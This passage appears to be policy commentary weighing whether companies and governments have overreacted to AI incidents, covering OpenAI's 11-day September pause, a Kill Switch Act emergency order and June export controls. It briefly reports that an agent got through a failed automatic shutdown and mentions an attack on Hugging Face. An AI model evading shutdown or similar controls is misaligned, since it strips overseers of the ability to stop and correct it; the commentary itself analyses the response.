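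Companies and governments have delayed more often than they have overreacted. Even the most likely example of overreaction, OpenAI's September pause, was sensible. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for 11 days after an agent asked a chatbot a question. The automatic shutdown had failed, and the company needed time to find out what else could get through the same gap. A two-day stop in July had preceded the attack on Hugging Face, and the September pause did not affect ordinary ChatGPT users.

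An emergency order under the Kill Switch Act could do more damage if officials used it carelessly, because shutting down a widely used model would also stop the lawful agents that hospitals and banks rely on. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring officials to try slowing or restricting a model first, unless the harm is immediate. It is harder to judge whether the June export controls were excessive, because the government has published so little about its reasons. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Even if the export controls were the right response, other institutions can't learn from them.
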